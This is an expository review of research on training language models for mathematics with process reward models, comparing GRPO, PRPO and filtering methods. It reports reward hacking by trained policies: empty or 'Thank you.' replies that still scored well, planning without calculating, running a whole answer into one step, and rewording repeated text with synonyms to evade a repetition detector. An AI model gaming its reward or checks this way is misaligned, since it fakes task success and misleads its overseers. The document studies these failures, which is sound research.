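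Cheng and colleagues' reward model did well on the usual tests. Using it to choose among 1,024 answers raised another model's accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6%, and it set a new record for finding the first error in a solution. It can also give negative scores. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The policy's average over five mathematics tests fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. Adding a verifier's verdicts for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

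In one training example, a wrong solution had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The reward model correctly gave negative scores to the mistaken calculations and positive scores to everything else. But summing the scores gave the planning steps returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave all six calculation steps negative returns, including two correct ones that had scored 0.90 and 0.70. Training therefore taught the policy to plan rather than calculate. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, a policy wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use and never worked out a number. The summing was at fault, because the scores had the right signs. Using the minimum instead of the sum gave all nine steps in the training example small negative returns, with the largest at the first mistake.

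Another mistake led policies to write an answer as one very long step. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other answers' average reward per step from the reward for each step. If that average is 0.2 and an answer's own rewards add up to 0.9, the answer ends at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 with two steps but 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 with six. The software started a new step at each double line break, so the policy stopped writing them. One such answer, a long unbroken text, gave √545 for a length that is 30. This fault also lay in how the rewards were combined, and a baseline that did not depend on the number of steps removed it.

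The minimum did not prevent policies from learning to write nothing useful. Their answers became "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty reply, and still scored well. The reward model scores each step from left to right, without access to what follows, and "Thank you." contains no error and might precede a solution. The problem was in the scores themselves, which measured whether a step was wrong and not whether the answer was complete. This began at training step 270 in the main run and happened in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone.

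Before that point, the policy trained with the minimum reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on a verifier alone, and took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Adding verdicts for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the result to 53.3%. All these figures come from the best saved version of each policy. The whole gain from 49.3% to 53.3% comes from one test of 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Two other starting models gained 2 to 3 points from the added verdicts.

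A verifier isn't a complete safeguard either. With the process rewards doubled, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the verifier first accepting long, repetitive answers as correct. Cheng and colleagues tried scoring such answers as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself using synonyms, which their repetition detector missed.

### Why answers can end too early

Normalisation can also give the policy a reason to write too few or too many steps. In the process-reward version of GRPO, as He and colleagues describe it, the trainer normalises the step scores across the whole group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Suppose the mean score is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10. If a solution still needs three steps that score 0.75 each, those steps contribute −1.5, while stopping contributes zero. The policy therefore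 has a reason to stop, even though each remaining step is probably correct. If the three steps scored 0.85 each, they would contribute +1.5, and the policy would have a reason to add more like them.

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, describe a related effect, which they call premature collapse. In their setup, each token's advantage is its own process reward minus the mean, without any later rewards. Suppose the first *t* tokens have an average advantage of −*a*, and the next token has an advantage of +*b*. They argue that the policy becomes less likely to reach that token when

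$$a\,t > b$$

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 1, eleven tokens of slightly below-average work are enough to outweigh the good step that follows. This happens because the trainer assigns the ordinary steps no credit for the good later step they made possible, even if the reward model has scored every step accurately.

Ding and colleagues assume that the gradients of different tokens are unrelated and about equally large, and they call their proof incomplete. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process rewards alone, its answers shrank to short, meaningless strings. This result fits their explanation, but it fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation equally well, since a reward model that fails to detect that an answer has ended would have the same effect.

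PRPO, their remedy, adds the whole answer's advantage to each step. It first rescales a step score *q*, which lies between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean and standard deviation:

$$A = \frac{q - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar R)$$

*R* is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *R̄* is the group mean. If half the group is correct, a mediocre step with a score of 0.4 gets +0.65 in a correct answer, so training no longer suppresses it. But a step with a score of 0.9 in a wrong answer still gets +0.38, so training can make a wrong solution more likely if its steps are plausible.

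On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.4% accuracy with PRPO, 64.2% with PURE and 61.2% with ordinary GRPO. PRPO's lead over PURE is a single problem. Two changes to PRPO had much larger effects. When the trainer took the mean and standard deviation from the sampled answers, accuracy peaked at 64.0% and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. The second change was to how PRPO divides answers. It normally divides them where the policy is least certain of its next token, a point that often marks a new line of thought. Dividing them into equal parts lowered accuracy to 29.8%, and dividing them at random points lowered it to 2.4%. Ding and colleagues suggest that badly placed cuts put right and wrong reasoning into the same segment, so no single score can separate them.

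### One reward model, used in two ways

The clearest evidence about combination comes from Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems with a frozen process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, three times for each setting:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 40.8% |
| Process scores only | 4.3% |
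| Process scores and correct final answer | 4.0% |
| Correct final answer, with process scores as a baseline | about 40.6% |

With process scores alone, the policy almost stopped boxing its final answer, doing so in only one of every 200 answers. The usual checker in these studies also accepts the last number in an unboxed answer, so the missing boxes don't explain the low accuracy by themselves. Singh and colleagues did not trace the cause. The policy may have dropped the box because a weak solution often becomes plainly wrong at the boxed result, so leaving it out avoids a below-average score. Adding the final-answer reward didn't help, presumably because the process scores still dominated the update.

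The same reward model did no harm as a baseline, but it brought no measurable benefit either. The trainer subtracted the model's score for the solution so far from the reward for the final answer. A baseline that depends only on the text before a token does not change the average gradient, for the same reason as the group baseline derived earlier. Errors in the scores can therefore add noise, but they can't favor useless steps on average. Results from the two uses of the same scores differed by 36 points, so poor separation alone can't explain the collapse.

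Singh and colleagues also found that good step scores can lower accuracy if they are weighted too heavily. They estimated the chance of success at several points in a solution by sampling continuations, and credited each segment with the change in that chance. A filler step leaves the chance unchanged, so it earns almost no credit. The part of the update that only step-level credit could supply pointed largely the same way as a separate estimate of what would raise accuracy, with an average cosine of 0.84 (1 means the same direction). With a low weight, the step reward changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. With a high weight, it lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with final-answer rewards alone. During one high-weight run, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the direction stayed right, with the cosine never dropping below 0.969. The policy became far more random and moved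 about 30 times as far from its starting point as in low-weight runs.

Such estimates also take a lot of compute. Sampling four continuations at each of five points accounted for 91% of all generated tokens. In the main comparison, the step reward led the final-answer reward by 1.5 points after the same number of updates but trailed it by 7.8 points after the same training time. In a longer study, four variants got as much training time as the final-answer reward needed, and none beat it.

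### Filtering by process scores

A baseline keeps the step score from being paid out. Filtering does too, and it has produced gains. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use process scores only to choose which answers to train on. Their method, PROF, has four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers and let a verifier divide them into right and wrong.
2. Average the step scores of each answer, with a deduction for answers that have only one step or too many.
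3. Keep the right answers with the highest averages. Keep either a random selection of the wrong answers or those with the lowest averages, so that the numbers of right and wrong answers are as equal as possible.
4. Train on the remaining answers with GRPO, using only the verifier's verdicts as the reward.

For comparison, they also blended the average step score into the reward. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over five mathematics tests.

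| Starting model | GRPO | Blended reward | Filter right answers only | Filter both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

With the blended reward, policies learned to write verbose, repetitive steps that raised the average, as in the invented example with three restatements. A better reward model didn't help. With blending, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 47.3% using a strong process reward model and 47.5% using a much smaller one. Filtering with the smaller model reached 51.0%, which again suggests that the main fault was in how the rewards were combined.

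Ding and colleagues found that adding the average step score to the reward raised accuracy on MATH from 61.2% to 64.0% for the smaller Qwen model and from 69.8% to 71.0% for the larger. They stopped each run early, which may have hidden later damage. On two competition tests, the larger model usually did worse with the averaged reward than with GRPO when given several attempts at each problem.

Filtering works even though the step scores only moderately separate sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Claude, acting as a judge, found flaws in 26% of the correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave before training. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding a random half. A filter can work with such weak scores because its errors do little harm. It may discard a good answer, but a wrong answer never gets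 a positive advantage, however high its steps score. After training, 6% of the correct answers had flaws with filtering, compared with 8% without it.

The filter still gives the policy a mild incentive to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, because only the right answers that the filter keeps can be reinforced. It also requires more sampling, although Ye and colleagues report that it kept a lead of almost 2 points over GRPO at equal estimated compute. Filtering the wrong answers by score left the Llama policy slightly worse than GRPO did. The process reward model was trained on Qwen's answers, so for a policy from another model family it is safer to filter only the right answers and choose the wrong ones at random.
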